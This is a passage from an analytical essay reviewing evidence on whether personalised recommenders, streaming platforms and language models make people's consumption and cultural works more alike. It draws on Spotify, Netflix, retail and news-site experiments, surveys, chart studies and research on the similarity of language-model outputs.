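Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the small effect on Last.fm to sparse data. The Last.fm simulation had more than six times as many items as the Amazon one and about a third as many people, so any two people's choices overlapped less from the start. Each person could play a few more of the popular artists without adding much to that overlap. On Amazon, where everyone chose from a smaller set, recommending the top items brought them many new buyers and quickly increased the overlap.

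This explanation is reasonable, but two datasets can't establish it, because the shopping and listening data differ in other ways, including what counts as an item. On Last.fm, an item was an artist. On Amazon, it seems to have been a type of product, such as coffee, and the 2025 study reports using 1,561 product categories. Two customers who buy different brands of coffee from different sellers would then count as buying the same thing. Researchers could test how much this matters by sorting the 9,254 Last.fm artists into about 1,400 styles and rerunning the simulation. If similarity then rose as sharply as it did on Amazon, the broad categories would be a better explanation than anything about shopping.

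Broad categories also hide substitution. If a customer gives up the coffee she has drunk for years because Amazon recommends a cheaper one, the simulation records two purchases of coffee and no change. The Last.fm data would not show a listener abandoning a favourite album for another by the same band. These simulations are therefore some evidence about whether recommendations make choices more alike, but almost none about whether people come to accept standard substitutes for particular things.

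Real music services offer far more choices than either simulation. Calvano and colleagues put the catalogues of Spotify and Apple Music at over 100 million tracks. With so many tracks, two listeners could follow recommendations all day and still share very few, unless the service fills everyone's lists from the same small part of the catalogue. A company could check for this without a simulation by counting how many different tracks it recommends across all its listeners in a month.

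## Does personalised recommendation narrow or widen what people consume?

Companies can test recommendations by randomly assigning users to different versions of a service. The results of these experiments seem to conflict, since recommendations spread consumption over more items in some and concentrated it on fewer in others.

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing recommendations with different baselines. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulated shop, for example, sales were more concentrated with the standard recommender than with no recommender, but less concentrated than with a best-seller list. Real experiments have variously compared recommendations with popularity charts, human editors and earlier algorithms.

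### Personal picks against popular ones

In spring 2019 Spotify was trying to interest more of its customers in podcasts. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, describes an experiment on 852,937 paying users in seventeen countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks, a row near the top of each user's home page, called "Podcasts to Try", suggested ten podcasts. For about half the users, a neural network picked the ten, based mainly on the music they had listened to. The others saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their own gender, age group and country.

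The personalised recommendations increased podcast plays per user by 28.9%. All of the increase came from people who would otherwise have played no podcasts.

To measure individual diversity, Holtz and colleagues sorted podcasts into thirteen categories, such as comedy and true crime, and calculated the Shannon entropy of each person's plays. If s is the share of someone's plays in a category, then

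Entropy = −Σ s × ln(s)

A person who plays only comedy scores 0. Someone who divides their plays evenly between two categories scores 0.69, and between four, 1.39.

Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower with personal picks. The two groups of listeners weren't strictly comparable, because the personal picks had attracted extra people. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast in either case, and found a similar fall, 11.3%. But across everyone in the experiment, including those who played nothing and so scored 0, average entropy rose by 21% because more people were listening to podcasts.

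Listeners also became less alike. The researchers measured how far each listener's mix of categories was from the average mix, and this distance rose by 6%, from 0.710 to 0.753. They call this a rise in aggregate diversity, but the measure is closer to how much listeners differ from one another. If all listeners divided their time equally among the thirteen categories, collective diversity would be at its maximum, but this measure would be zero.

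The baseline made this result likely. In the popularity group, two Danish women aged 26 and 28 would have seen the same ten podcasts whatever music they liked, so personalised recommendations could hardly have made their choices more alike.

The fall in individual diversity is hard to interpret because the measure, entropy, depends on how podcast makers label their shows. *World's Best Parents* had four category tags, so each play counted as a quarter of a play in each category. Someone who played nothing else would have an entropy of 1.39, while someone who switched between three true-crime shows with one tag each would have an entropy of 0. If the neural network tended to pick shows with fewer tags, entropy would have fallen even if people's listening was just as varied. Holtz and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the fall was due to this.

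They also compared plays that began on the home page, where the suggestions appeared, with plays that began elsewhere in the app:

| Effect of personal picks | Home page | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Plays per user | +55.8% | +10.5% |
| Entropy of each listener's plays | −17.7% | −3.3% |
| Difference between listeners | +14.0% | No clear change |

Holtz and colleagues take the right-hand column as a sign that recommendations can affect what people look for on their own, and perhaps their preferences. A simpler explanation is that someone who discovers a podcast on the home page may find the next episode through the search box or their library.

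### Recommendations against none

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) analyses what happened when a large North American retailer switched off recommendations for some visitors to its Canadian website for two weeks in August 2013. About three-quarters of the 1,138,238 visitors saw no recommendations. The rest saw a panel of them on each product page, based either on what other people had viewed or on what other people had bought.

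Both kinds of panel concentrated purchases, and the one based on purchases had the larger effect. The shop sorted its products into narrow categories, such as speakers or desktop computers. The best-selling category accounted for 2.2% of purchases without recommendations and 5.6% with the purchase-based panel. The share of the top five categories rose from 10.0% to 14.5%.

Buyers who saw the purchase-based panel bought about 5% more items each. Sales rose in the less popular categories too, but they rose more in the popular ones. The smaller share of niche products therefore doesn't mean that customers had given them up for best-sellers.

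Lee and Hosanagar found no clear change in individual diversity, but they had little chance of detecting one. They calculated each customer's Gini coefficient over every category in the shop, including those the customer never bought from. With 963 narrow categories, buying equally from two instead of only one lowers the score from 0.9990 to just 0.9979. Most buyers bought only one item in the two weeks, so their scores couldn't vary.

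To see more clearly what individuals did, the researchers linked any two categories that the same customer had bought from. Each of the top five categories was linked to an average of 36 others without recommendations and 52 with the purchase-based panel. Customers seem to have combined more kinds of product while converging on the same popular ones, which is the diversity paradox that appeared in simulations. Among films, individual diversity clearly rose as collective diversity fell, but the evidence is weak because only 993 people in the whole experiment bought a film.

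The different baselines surely explain some of the contrast with Spotify, since a shopper without a panel has to search or browse, while a Spotify user without personal picks still saw a chart. But the two studies also measured different things, and the retailer's recommender had less data about many of its users. About half of the retailer's visitors were new to the site, and with no history to draw on, the panel showed the same items to every new visitor looking at a given product. Spotify's neural network could use each person's music listening from the start. The retailer's panel was therefore less personal, and for many visitors it was mainly a list of what was popular with people who had looked at the same product.

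### An algorithm against an editor

Before news sites had recommenders, they showed everyone the same front page. *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2020) reports an experiment on a German news site with more than 20 million visitors a month. Between December 2017 and May 2018, the site randomly divided visits into two groups. In one, a human editor arranged the whole front page. In the other, an algorithm chose the article in fourth place from those the editor had selected, and the rest stayed in the editor's order.

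Across all visits, the algorithm attracted slightly fewer clicks than the editor. In comparisons between visits by the same reader, it attracted about 4% more clicks to the fourth article and about 1% more clicks overall. The difference depended on how much data the algorithm had on the reader. The editor did better with people who had visited up to five times, the algorithm did better after about ten visits, and its advantage stopped growing after about fifty. The editor also did better on days with major breaking news.

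A programming error provided a further test by limiting the algorithm to data from 2017 for the first six days of January 2018. As its data became more out of date each day, clicks on the article it chose fell further.

Claussen and colleagues report that readers' choices covered a narrower range of topics when the algorithm filled the fourth place. People who already read a lot of politics, for example, read proportionally more of it. The narrowing was greater among readers with more extreme political views. If sports readers likewise get more sport, the two groups should become less alike, as the podcast listeners did.

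This is a considerable effect for such a small change, because the fourth article received only about 3% of the site's clicks. But the editor's front page isn't a neutral standard, because editors deliberately mix topics, partly to suit an average reader rather than any actual one. A reader who skips the business news to get to the football gets a narrower range of news from the algorithm, but may also be better served by it. News is a special case because whether someone reads about politics may matter to other people, whereas few people are affected if a neighbour stops listening to jazz.

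The algorithm had no reading history for new visitors, so it relied on what other readers were clicking. A personalised slot can therefore start by showing what is popular and become more personal with each visit, which could make the newest users' reading more alike and the most regular users' reading less alike.

### New algorithms against old ones

Almost everyone on a large streaming service already gets personalised recommendations, so it is useful to know what happens as those recommendations improve. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, studied this with 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every update Netflix made. The updates were routine, such as changing how much weight the recommender gave to a thumbs-up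 during training, and none aimed to promote less popular titles.

To measure concentration, the researchers used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which economists usually apply to the market shares of companies. It squares each title's share of viewing and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The HHI is 0.01 if 100 titles each have 1% of plays, and 1 if a single title has them all. It equals the chance that two plays picked at random are of the same title. With millions of viewers, two random plays almost always come from different people, so the HHI also indicates how often one viewer's choice matches another's.

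The updates reduced the HHI of recommendations by 5.7% and the HHI of plays by 1.2%. This is like going from 100 equally popular titles to 106 in what Netflix recommended, but only to 101 in what people watched. Viewing shifted from the top 5% of titles, which the researchers call superstars, almost entirely to moderately popular ones. The bottom half of the catalogue hardly gained anything.

#### Why the middle gains

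Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which a recommender that can't predict someone's taste well suggests a hit. Suppose a viewer values a moderately popular documentary at 2 and a hit thriller at 1.5, and a recommendation adds 1 to a title's value. If the recommender doesn't predict that she likes documentaries, it suggests the thriller, and she chooses it because she now values it at 2.5, compared with 2 for the documentary. An improved recommender suggests the documentary, and she chooses that because she values it at 3, compared with 1.5 for the thriller.

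Another viewer is less inclined to watch anything. He values the documentary at −0.5, the thriller at −2 and watching nothing at 0. Recommending the thriller raises its value only to −1, so he turns the television off, but recommending the documentary raises its value to 0.5, so he watches it. Better recommendations should therefore increase viewing as well as spread it across more titles.

Fans of hits gain little from the improvement because the old recommender already suggested hits to them. The least popular titles gain little because they have too few viewers for the recommender to learn who likes them, and because hardly anyone would rank them first anyway. The model also implies that moderately popular titles benefit most only while recommenders are at an intermediate stage. Improving a much worse recommender, or a nearly perfect one, might help these titles less.

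In this model, a *weak* recommender makes people accept a standard substitute. The first viewer would have chosen the documentary on her own, but the recommendation led her to the thriller. This is similar to what critics of platforms describe, though it happens because of a lack of information, not because the company benefits from making people alike. But the model can't represent a viewer who wants one particular film and no other, because a large enough bonus will always change a viewer's choice.

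#### More titles, slightly less time on each

People with the updated recommender watched for 0.37% longer and played 1.2% more different titles, which implies that the average time per title fell by about 0.8%. This could mean that viewers committed less to each title, but the average would also fall if they watched their favourites as before and tried a few extra things. Aridor and colleagues found that people tend to like titles less the more of them they play, which fits the second explanation. The number of titles that people watched for at least 30 minutes (or to the end, if shorter) rose by 1.3%, so they weren't only sampling and giving up.

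These are small changes from two months of work on a system that was already two decades old. They show the direction of Netflix's improvements in early 2025, but both groups had personalised recommendations throughout, so the effect of personalisation as a whole could be much larger or in the opposite direction.

#### Removing the current recommender from a model

Zielnicki and colleagues estimated the larger effect by using their model of Netflix viewing to calculate how often people would watch something, and how concentrated their viewing would be, if Netflix replaced its current recommendations with a simpler kind. One alternative was matrix factorisation, an older technique that describes viewers and titles with short lists of numbers. Netflix's recommendations relied on it about ten years ago.

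| Replacement | Engagement | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

The table shows that, within a single model, the recommender's effect depends on the baseline. Netflix's current recommender makes viewing slightly more concentrated than random suggestions would, but much less concentrated than a list of the most popular titles would.

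Zielnicki and colleagues conclude that either of the two non-random alternatives would reduce diversity, but this conclusion depends on the HHI, since the Gini coefficient hardly moves. The HHI is very sensitive to the biggest titles. For example, if ten films in a catalogue of 100 have 10% of the viewing each, and one of them grows to 28% while the other nine shrink to 8%, the HHI rises by 36%, from 0.10 to 0.136. The Gini rises by only 2%, from 0.90 to 0.918, because the 90 unwatched films had already made it high. The HHI is more useful for judging whether viewers all watch the same few hits, but neither increase reflects any change in the viewing of the other 90 films.

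These figures are estimates from a model, and Netflix didn't show anyone the alternative recommendations. The model assumes that a recommendation has the same effect whichever algorithm produced it. But people who kept seeing random suggestions would soon ignore them, so the loss of engagement would probably be larger than 16%. The comparison also used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation, not the system Netflix actually used. A well-tuned version might have come closer to the current recommender.

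The same model suggests that recommendations mostly go to people who were already inclined to accept them. Zielnicki and colleagues compared how likely viewers are to watch a title when Netflix recommends it to them with how likely an average viewer is to watch it without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference arose because the targeted viewers were more likely to watch the title anyway, and 42% because they responded more strongly to the recommendation than other people would have. Only 7% came from the effect the recommendation would have on an average viewer. This makes it less likely that Netflix creates wants from nothing, although the model takes viewers' current tastes as given and can't show whether years of earlier recommendations helped form them.

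### Recommended and self-directed listening

Anderson and colleagues compared what Spotify listeners play when the service chooses for them with what they play when they choose for themselves. They used records from July 2019, which covered more than 100 million listeners and about 70 billion plays. They counted a play as self-directed if it came from a search, the listener's own library or a playlist made by another user. Plays from radio stations, personalised playlists and playlists by Spotify's editors counted as programmed. They left out users of the free service, who have less control over what they hear.

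Researchers compared songs by placing them in a space where songs that often appear in the same playlists are close together. They found the centre of each person's listening and calculated how similar the songs were to it on average. A score of 1 means that the songs all lie in the same direction, and lower scores mean more varied listening. Two songs at right angles, for example, score 0.71. For the vast majority of subscribers, self-directed listening was more varied than programmed listening.

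Recommendations may have narrowed what these people heard, but people also use the two kinds of listening for different purposes. Someone who plays a jazz station during dinner wants to hear jazz, and may explore other music on her own at the weekend. A radio station based on one song is supposed to play similar songs. Anderson and colleagues mention both explanations but don't claim to know which is right. Their category of programmed listening also includes playlists compiled by people, so the comparison isn't strictly between humans and algorithms.

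The gap varied with age. Compared with listeners over 45, those aged 18 to 24 had more varied self-directed listening and less varied programmed listening. This is hard to explain by the software alone, unless it works differently for young people. Young people may instead use it differently.

#### Following the same listeners for a year

Anderson and colleagues also followed subscribers from July 2018 to July 2019. Those whose listening became more varied had shifted towards their own playlists and away from programmed music. Following the same people over time gives better evidence than comparing different people at one moment, because lasting differences between adventurous and unadventurous people can't alone explain the result. But a change in someone's life could cause both shifts. For example, a man whose new girlfriend loves salsa might search for salsa and make playlists for her.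 His listening would become more varied even if the recommendations he used before had not narrowed it.

People with narrow tastes may also have more reason to rely on recommendations. In a separate randomised experiment, choosing songs for their relevance to a listener's taste mattered much more to people with narrow tastes than to people with broad ones. If recommendations work better for people with narrow tastes, those people will probably use them more, which would link recommendations to narrow listening even if neither caused the other.

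How varied a person's listening was, compared with other people's, stayed fairly stable. The correlation between one month's variety score and the next month's was 0.72, and after a year it was still 0.56. These correlations don't show whether Spotify narrowed people's taste, because they would have been just as high if everyone's listening had narrowed by the same amount.

Spotify could settle the matter by doing what the Canadian retailer did. It could hide programmed music from a random group of subscribers for a year and see whether their listening became more varied or they just played their favourite albums more often.

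### What the records leave out

Two of the experiments lasted two weeks, and Netflix's lasted two months. The effects of Spotify's podcast suggestions shrank quickly once the experiment ended, which Holtz and colleagues take as a sign that a company can correct its course. But the row of suggestions disappeared as soon as someone played or followed a podcast, so many listeners made only one choice from it. The quick fading of such a small influence is weak evidence about the effect of ten years of daily recommendations.

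The experiments also compare groups on the same platform, so what one group watches can affect the other. If a new recommender leads half of Netflix's subscribers to a documentary, the other half may hear about it from friends, which reduces the measured difference between the groups. Eventually, studios might commission more documentaries, which both groups would see. The feedback loops that simulations are meant to capture occur mostly between recommendations and the whole population, so comparing two groups within it can miss them.

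Company involvement is another limitation. The Netflix experiment's authors all worked for Netflix at the time. Of the Netflix model's six authors, five were employees with a financial stake in the company and the sixth was a paid contractor. Spotify employed four of the podcast study's six authors and all five of the music-listening study's authors. Outsiders can't repeat the work, because the companies hold the data and decide which experiments to run.

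Even so, the findings are not always favourable to the company. Both Spotify studies linked recommendations to narrower listening. But in both, subscribers with varied tastes were also less likely to leave, which gave Spotify a commercial reason to care. Companies have less reason to investigate an effect that makes listeners worse off without reducing revenue, and even less reason to publish it.

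Finally, a platform's records cover only what people do on that platform. Suppose Netflix's licence for an old comedy series runs out, and three viewers with identical viewing records respond differently. One buys the series on disc, another subscribes to the rival service that now has it, and the third watches a different comedy on Netflix and forgets the old one. Netflix could see that the third viewer had accepted a substitute, but it couldn't tell whether the other two still wanted the series or had lost interest in comedy.

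## Have whole populations' tastes, and the works made for them, become more alike?

Surveys can fill some of the gaps in platform records, because researchers can ask people about everything they watch and listen to, whether on Netflix, on the radio or on CD. They can also ask people who don't use streaming services.

### Streamers and non-streamers in France

Coavoux and Aussant (2025), in *Streaming Platforms, Filter Bubbles, and Cultural Inequalities*, used a 2018 French survey to estimate how streaming affects the variety of what people consume. About a quarter of music listeners used a streaming service (1,953 of 7,968), and the shares for films and television series were similar.

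Comparing music streamers directly with other listeners would have been misleading. The streamers were 40 years old on average, and the others were 54. Some 21% of the streamers had a graduate degree, compared with 8% of the others, and sociologists have found that the upper middle class values varied tastes as a mark of status. Coavoux and Aussant therefore used matching, comparing the streamers with non-streamers who resembled them in age, income, education and other characteristics, such as how many genres of music they had listened to at the age of twelve and how many their parents had listened to.

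After matching, streamers still consumed a wider variety of music, films and series. They were also more open to works from other countries. The effect was much larger for series than for music or films.

The researchers measured how many genres people said they liked, which is closer to a preference than a record of plays is. In the main analysis, the differences in this number for music and films were small enough to be due to chance. They became statistically significant when the researchers stopped matching people on their digital habits or added people aged 15 to 20. The evidence that streamers consume more kinds of music and film is therefore stronger than the evidence that they like more kinds.

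Matching can only balance characteristics that the survey recorded. Suppose two women have the same job, schooling and childhood, but one is more curious about foreign television and subscribes to Netflix for that reason. Her curiosity would explain both the subscription and the variety in what she watches, but the researchers would credit the variety to Netflix. Coavoux and Aussant also checked outcomes that streaming shouldn't affect, such as how many kinds of radio programme people listened to, and found no clear difference between the groups. This makes general curiosity a less likely explanation, but someone can be curious about foreign series without caring what is on the radio.

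Coavoux and Aussant suggest that streaming changes what the market offers people more than how they experience culture. If so, the larger catalogue may matter more than the recommendations. They also conclude that streaming widens the gap between social classes in how varied their consumption is, which would make the French population less alike in that respect.

But the study measured how varied each person's consumption was, not how much different people's consumption overlapped. Our four listeners each widened their range by adding the same two hits, which also made them more alike. *Does Music Streaming Favor the Mainstream?*, a research summary from the Marketing Science Institute, similarly reports that streaming algorithms appear to make listeners more alike and to favour promoted artists, while people's listening expands and aggregate diversity hardly changes.

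### Are countries converging?

Music charts are one way to test whether platforms are making the world's tastes alike, because if they were, we might expect the same songs to top the charts everywhere. In *Pop Internationalism* (2013), Fernando Ferreira and Joel Waldfogel studied charts from 22 countries going back to 1960 and found that listeners favoured music from their own country. This bias had grown sharply in the most recent decade they covered, before streaming was common.

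In *Cultural Divergence in Popular Music* (2021), Pablo Bello and David Garcia analyzed four years of Spotify and iTunes charts from 39 countries. From 2017 onwards, the charts together contained a growing number of different songs and artists, so the countries' charts were becoming less alike.

Both tendencies appeared in the summer of 2026. According to Urgas, in *Monoculture is dead, long live the monoculture*, "Rein Me In" by the English singers Sam Fender and Olivia Dean topped the British chart for 23 weeks, breaking a record from 1953. "Choosin' Texas" by Ella Langley, a country singer from Alabama, spent 20 weeks at the top in America. The two countries had different favourites for months, until "Choosin' Texas" replaced "Rein Me In" at the top of the British chart.

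Charts are a limited guide to what a population listens to. Trapital's *Why Everything Feels The Same Now* cites figures from the BPI, which represents British record companies, showing that the top 100 tracks' share of British listening has fallen. Most listening can therefore change without the chart changing, and vice versa. Charts also can't show whether two people in the same country have become more alike.

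Different songs may also sound alike. The Polish and Brazilian charts could share no songs, for example, even though Poland's biggest hit is a Polish rap over the same kind of beat as Brazil's. Trapital argues that something like this has happened across the media, as people follow different artists and shows whose formats and language are increasingly similar. To test that, researchers have to examine the works as well as the audiences.

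### When creators copy and when they specialise

Creators have reasons to adapt to a platform's rules. Spotify counts a stream after 30 seconds of listening, and a six-minute song earns no more per stream than a two-minute one, so a songwriter who wants more streams may write shorter songs and put the chorus near the start. TikTok makes imitation easy, since a user can take an extract from an existing video, add a filter and film a new version within seconds. Noema's *Hyperconnected Culture And Its Discontents* says that the overwhelming majority of new TikTok videos riff on other TikToks.

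Platforms can also reward creators for being different. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022) mention in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* that musicians have changed the length and structure of their songs to suit Spotify, but personalisation has led studios to make low-budget films for specific audiences. They built a mathematical model to work out when each outcome occurs.

In the model, each producer makes one item, and the platform shows each user the item that suits them best. A producer's profit is the number of users it wins minus the cost of making the item. Suppose there are two listeners, one who cares only about lyrics and one who cares only about rhythm. A specialist could make a song that scores q for lyrics and 0 for rhythm, worth q to the first listener and nothing to the second. A generalist could make a song that scores q for both, worth q to each listener.

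The cost of a song with scores a and b is

Cost = (√(a² + b²))^β

where β determines how steeply costs rise with quality. If β is 2, for example, doubling both scores makes the song four times as expensive. The costs of the two songs are then

Specialist's song = q^β

Generalist's song = (√2 × q)^β = 2^(β/2) × q^β

The generalist's song can win two listeners instead of one. If β is 1, it costs only 1.4 times as much as the specialist's song, so it costs less per listener. It costs twice as much if β is 2 and four times as much if β is 4. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that for these two listeners, all producers can settle on the same genre only when β is 2 or less, and that different genres appear above that.

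The threshold is higher when listeners have more similar tastes. For two equally large groups whose tastes point in directions separated by an angle θ, it is

β* = 2 / (1 − cos θ)

The threshold is 2 when the groups' tastes have nothing in common (an angle of 90 degrees) and 4 when the angle is 60 degrees. When the tastes are identical there is no threshold, because producers never gain by specialising. So if platforms made people's tastes more alike, producers would have more reason to copy one another, which could reinforce the change.

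The threshold depends on how quickly costs rise with quality, not on how high they are, so a new tool that made every song ten times cheaper to produce would not change it. The number of producers does not affect it either. When all producers make the same genre, they compete only on quality and their profits fall to zero, but specialists can make money because fewer rivals compete for the same listeners.

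The model assumes that the platform knows everyone's tastes perfectly. If it couldn't tell the two listeners apart, it would treat them as the same average person, and producers would all make songs for that person. Better recommendations should therefore encourage more specialised work. In line with this, improving the recommender in the Netflix experiment moved viewing from the biggest titles to moderately popular ones, though the experiment was too short to affect what studios made.

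### Leek's case for convergence

The data scientist Lauren Leek argues the opposite, that more personalisation produces more sameness. In *Temperature Zero for Culture* (August 2026), she described looking for a flat in The Hague and recognising every one she saw, down to the matt black taps and the plant on the windowsill. She thinks one mechanism explains sameness in shopping streets, Billboard hits, films and AI-generated personas.

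Most recommenders learn by reducing their prediction errors. If a program minimises the square of its errors, its best prediction of an uncertain outcome is the average of the possible outcomes. Leek calls personalisation "regression to the collective mean". She infers that a program will treat someone like the crowd when its predictions about them are uncertain, and that more data won't prevent this because some uncertainty always remains.

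The first part is right, but the conclusion about data doesn't follow. Suppose 60% of viewers would rate a thriller 9 and a documentary 3, and the other 40% would do the reverse. With no information about a viewer, a program predicts 6.6 for the thriller and 5.4 for the documentary, so it recommends the thriller to everyone. Now suppose one viewer's history makes it 80% likely that she belongs to the smaller group. The program predicts 4.2 for the thriller and 7.8 for the documentary, and recommends the documentary. It is still minimising squared error under uncertainty, but the data have moved its prediction away from the majority's preference. Leek's mechanism therefore describes recommenders well when they have little information about their users, as with the Canadian retailer's panels for first-time visitors.

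#### London's high streets

For her first test, Leek mapped about 18,000 restaurants, cafes and other food outlets on 640 London high streets. She labelled each outlet by cuisine and counted any name that appeared three or more times in the city as a chain. She then scored how similar each pair of streets was, from 0 for no cuisines in common to 1 for an identical mix. On average, a pair shared almost half of its mix. The quarter of streets with the fewest chains were the most distinctive.

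Leek says she compared about sixty thousand pairs of streets, but 640 streets make 204,480 pairs, and about 350 streets would make sixty thousand. She presumably left out streets with too few places to eat, which is sensible, but the result then describes only the busier half of London's high streets.

A larger problem is that the map shows London at one moment. Streets that are similar today may have been just as similar in 1990, or more so. The link between chains and similarity also has other explanations. Streets near stations and offices attract chains, and they would probably have many sandwich shops and coffee bars even if all of them were independent.

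Leek reports that the bakery chain Gail's chooses sites with an AI system that learns from its existing branches, and that the sandwich chain Pret uses hundreds of data points. Software that looks for places similar to those where a bakery has already succeeded could well make streets more alike. But it differs from a recommender because it predicts where customers are rather than ranking options for them. Leek could test its effect by comparing old and new business directories to see whether streets became alike faster after chains adopted such software.

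Her measure would also miss much of the substitution that worries critics. If a Pret replaces a family sandwich bar that people had visited for thirty years, the street's mix of cuisines stays the same. The Londoner describes chains replacing other chains in Holborn, where a journalist looking for lunch found newer ones such as Farmer J and Black Sheep instead of familiar ones such as Costa and Wagamama. Someone attached to the local Wagamama has lost a place they liked, but the street may be no more standardised than before.

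#### More products, but not necessarily more variety

The economist Tim Harford replied to Leek in October in *Is the modern economy a bit… samey?* (2026). He suggests that she may be seeing only what her phone has selected for her, and would find plenty of variety if she ignored her phone. He also quotes an estimate that a city like New York offers at least 10 billion distinct products and services, compared with a few hundred in a traditional hunter-gatherer society.

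Harford sees the underlying question as how businesses and customers balance exploring new options against repeating what works. People should explore more when experiments are cheap and when they have a long time to enjoy what they find. He sees little sign that either condition has worsened. A new writer can try out ideas on Substack at almost no cost, and real interest rates are lower than in the 1980s and 1990s, which should make businesses more patient. He therefore suspects that the economy may be more varied than ever.

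This is a reasonable challenge to Leek, but the number of products is weak evidence about which ones people choose. Ten billion products could exist while most people bought the same few hundred. Publishing an experiment is also cheap, but people may never find it.

### What changed before platforms

Complaints about sameness are much older than recommenders. Murrell recalls in *The age of average* that the architect Rem Koolhaas asked in his 1995 essay *The Generic City* whether cities were becoming "all the same", like airports. Such complaints are weak evidence, but researchers have also measured how music changed before streaming.

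In *Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music* (2012), Joan Serrà and colleagues analysed recordings from 1955 to 2010 and found that sequences of notes had become less varied, common instrumental sounds more common, and recordings louder. Spotify only opened in the United States in 2011, so it can't have caused these changes.

Matthias Mauch and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *The Evolution of Popular Music* (2015), which analysed about 17,000 songs from the American Hot 100 between 1960 and 2010. The variety of the charts fell in the 1980s and then recovered, with no steady trend towards sameness. The two groups used different recordings and measures, so both could be right about what they measured. A study that finds today's hits more alike than those of 1986 or 1996 would still have to show that the change sped up when platforms spread before attributing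 it to them.

Films have become more repetitive by at least one measure. Aria Schrecker notes in *Why is pop culture dying?* (Works in Progress, December 2026) that all five of the highest-grossing films of 2025 came from existing franchises, and that the last original film to lead the annual box office was *Avatar* in 2009. The most streamed show for adults in 2025, *Grey's Anatomy*, first appeared in 2005.

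Schrecker blames shrinking profits. The internet has made so much entertainment free or nearly free that people are less willing to pay for any one film or book. Studios and publishers can afford fewer risks, so they spend their money on names audiences already know. She gives the example of novels for teenagers, where publishers looked for a successor to *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games* throughout the 2010s. After the pandemic, several of the largest closed their teenage imprints.

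If Schrecker is right, platforms are partly responsible, but because of their prices, not their rankings. Netflix would still make people less willing to buy a cinema ticket if it replaced its recommender with a random list. In her account, what people want also differs from what companies supply. She says audiences have grown tired of new releases and gone back to older music, books and television in search of something fresh. People who do that haven't come to prefer sequels, even if sequels dominate the box office.

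### AI systems that write for everyone

A language model can write for millions of people at once, so any pattern in its writing will appear in a great deal of text. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted the answers to vectors and compared them, with unrelated texts scoring close to 0 and identical texts scoring 1.

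A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of the Chinese model Qwen gave identical mottos beginning "Empower Your Journey". When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of them compared it to a river.

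Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate how alike the answers are. Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but say this is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief. These typically scored about 0.7 because they shared a topic and a style.

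Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61% for all pairs of answers to the same request, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Some real repetition therefore remains, but less than the original comparison suggests.

The river illustrates both points. In a new test with 15 recent models, it appeared in 80.5% of the metaphors about time, but time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. When they told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, although the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise.

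People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so we would need to know how often they do it today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for a small pilot, but suspected that most of the answers came from language models.

#### A comparison with human designers

In *Design Creativity Bench*, a study of web design, Rusia, Bhole and colleagues (2026) gave 15 leading AI models and a group of human designers the same 160 briefs, such as a dashboard for a hospital's patient queue. They scored how different two designs were from 0 to 1, looking mainly at layout and ignoring superficial changes such as new text or icons.

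| | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from other models' designs for the same brief | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Difference between designs for two related briefs | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Requirements met | 93–99% | 98% |

The second row compares, for example, account settings pages for two different kinds of product. Human designers changed the layout a lot, but models tended to reuse it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra differed most from its competitors (0.65) but also repeated itself more than any other model (0.47). Someone who compared only one design from each model would have thought GPT-6 Astra was the most original.

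The top row shows that models' designs are closer to one another than to human designs. The researchers measured human designs against models' designs, so this row doesn't show that two humans given the same brief would differ more than two models. The human designers could also adapt examples from public galleries, which may have helped them vary their layouts. Still, the second row is good evidence that models' designs changed less than people's did when the brief changed.

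#### Similar answers, different tastes

Language models' answers could influence people's own work. For *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser gave some short-story writers ideas from a language model. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative and enjoyable on average, but the stories were more alike than those of writers who worked alone. This may be only because the writers started from similar suggestions. The experiment doesn't show that they came to prefer such stories.

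Jiang and colleagues measured people's preferences by collecting 31,250 ratings of models' answers, with 25 people judging each example. People often disagreed about which of two answers was better, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. In these cases, the programs that developers use to score answers during training matched human ratings less well.

Outputs may become more alike even if what people want doesn't change. If a scoring program learns a single standard from people who disagree, developers who train a model to score highly will get answers that fit that standard rather than any particular person. But the ratings come from one period, so we can't tell from them whether people's tastes have become more or less varied since chatbots appeared.

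### AI systems that choose for everyone

AI systems have also begun to shop for people. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) describes Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which can compare products, fill a customer's basket and make routine purchases. Google has announced a common standard that lets AI systems work with many shops and payment companies. An AI system that searches beyond one shop could find products its user would never have come across, but it could also buy the same thing for everybody.

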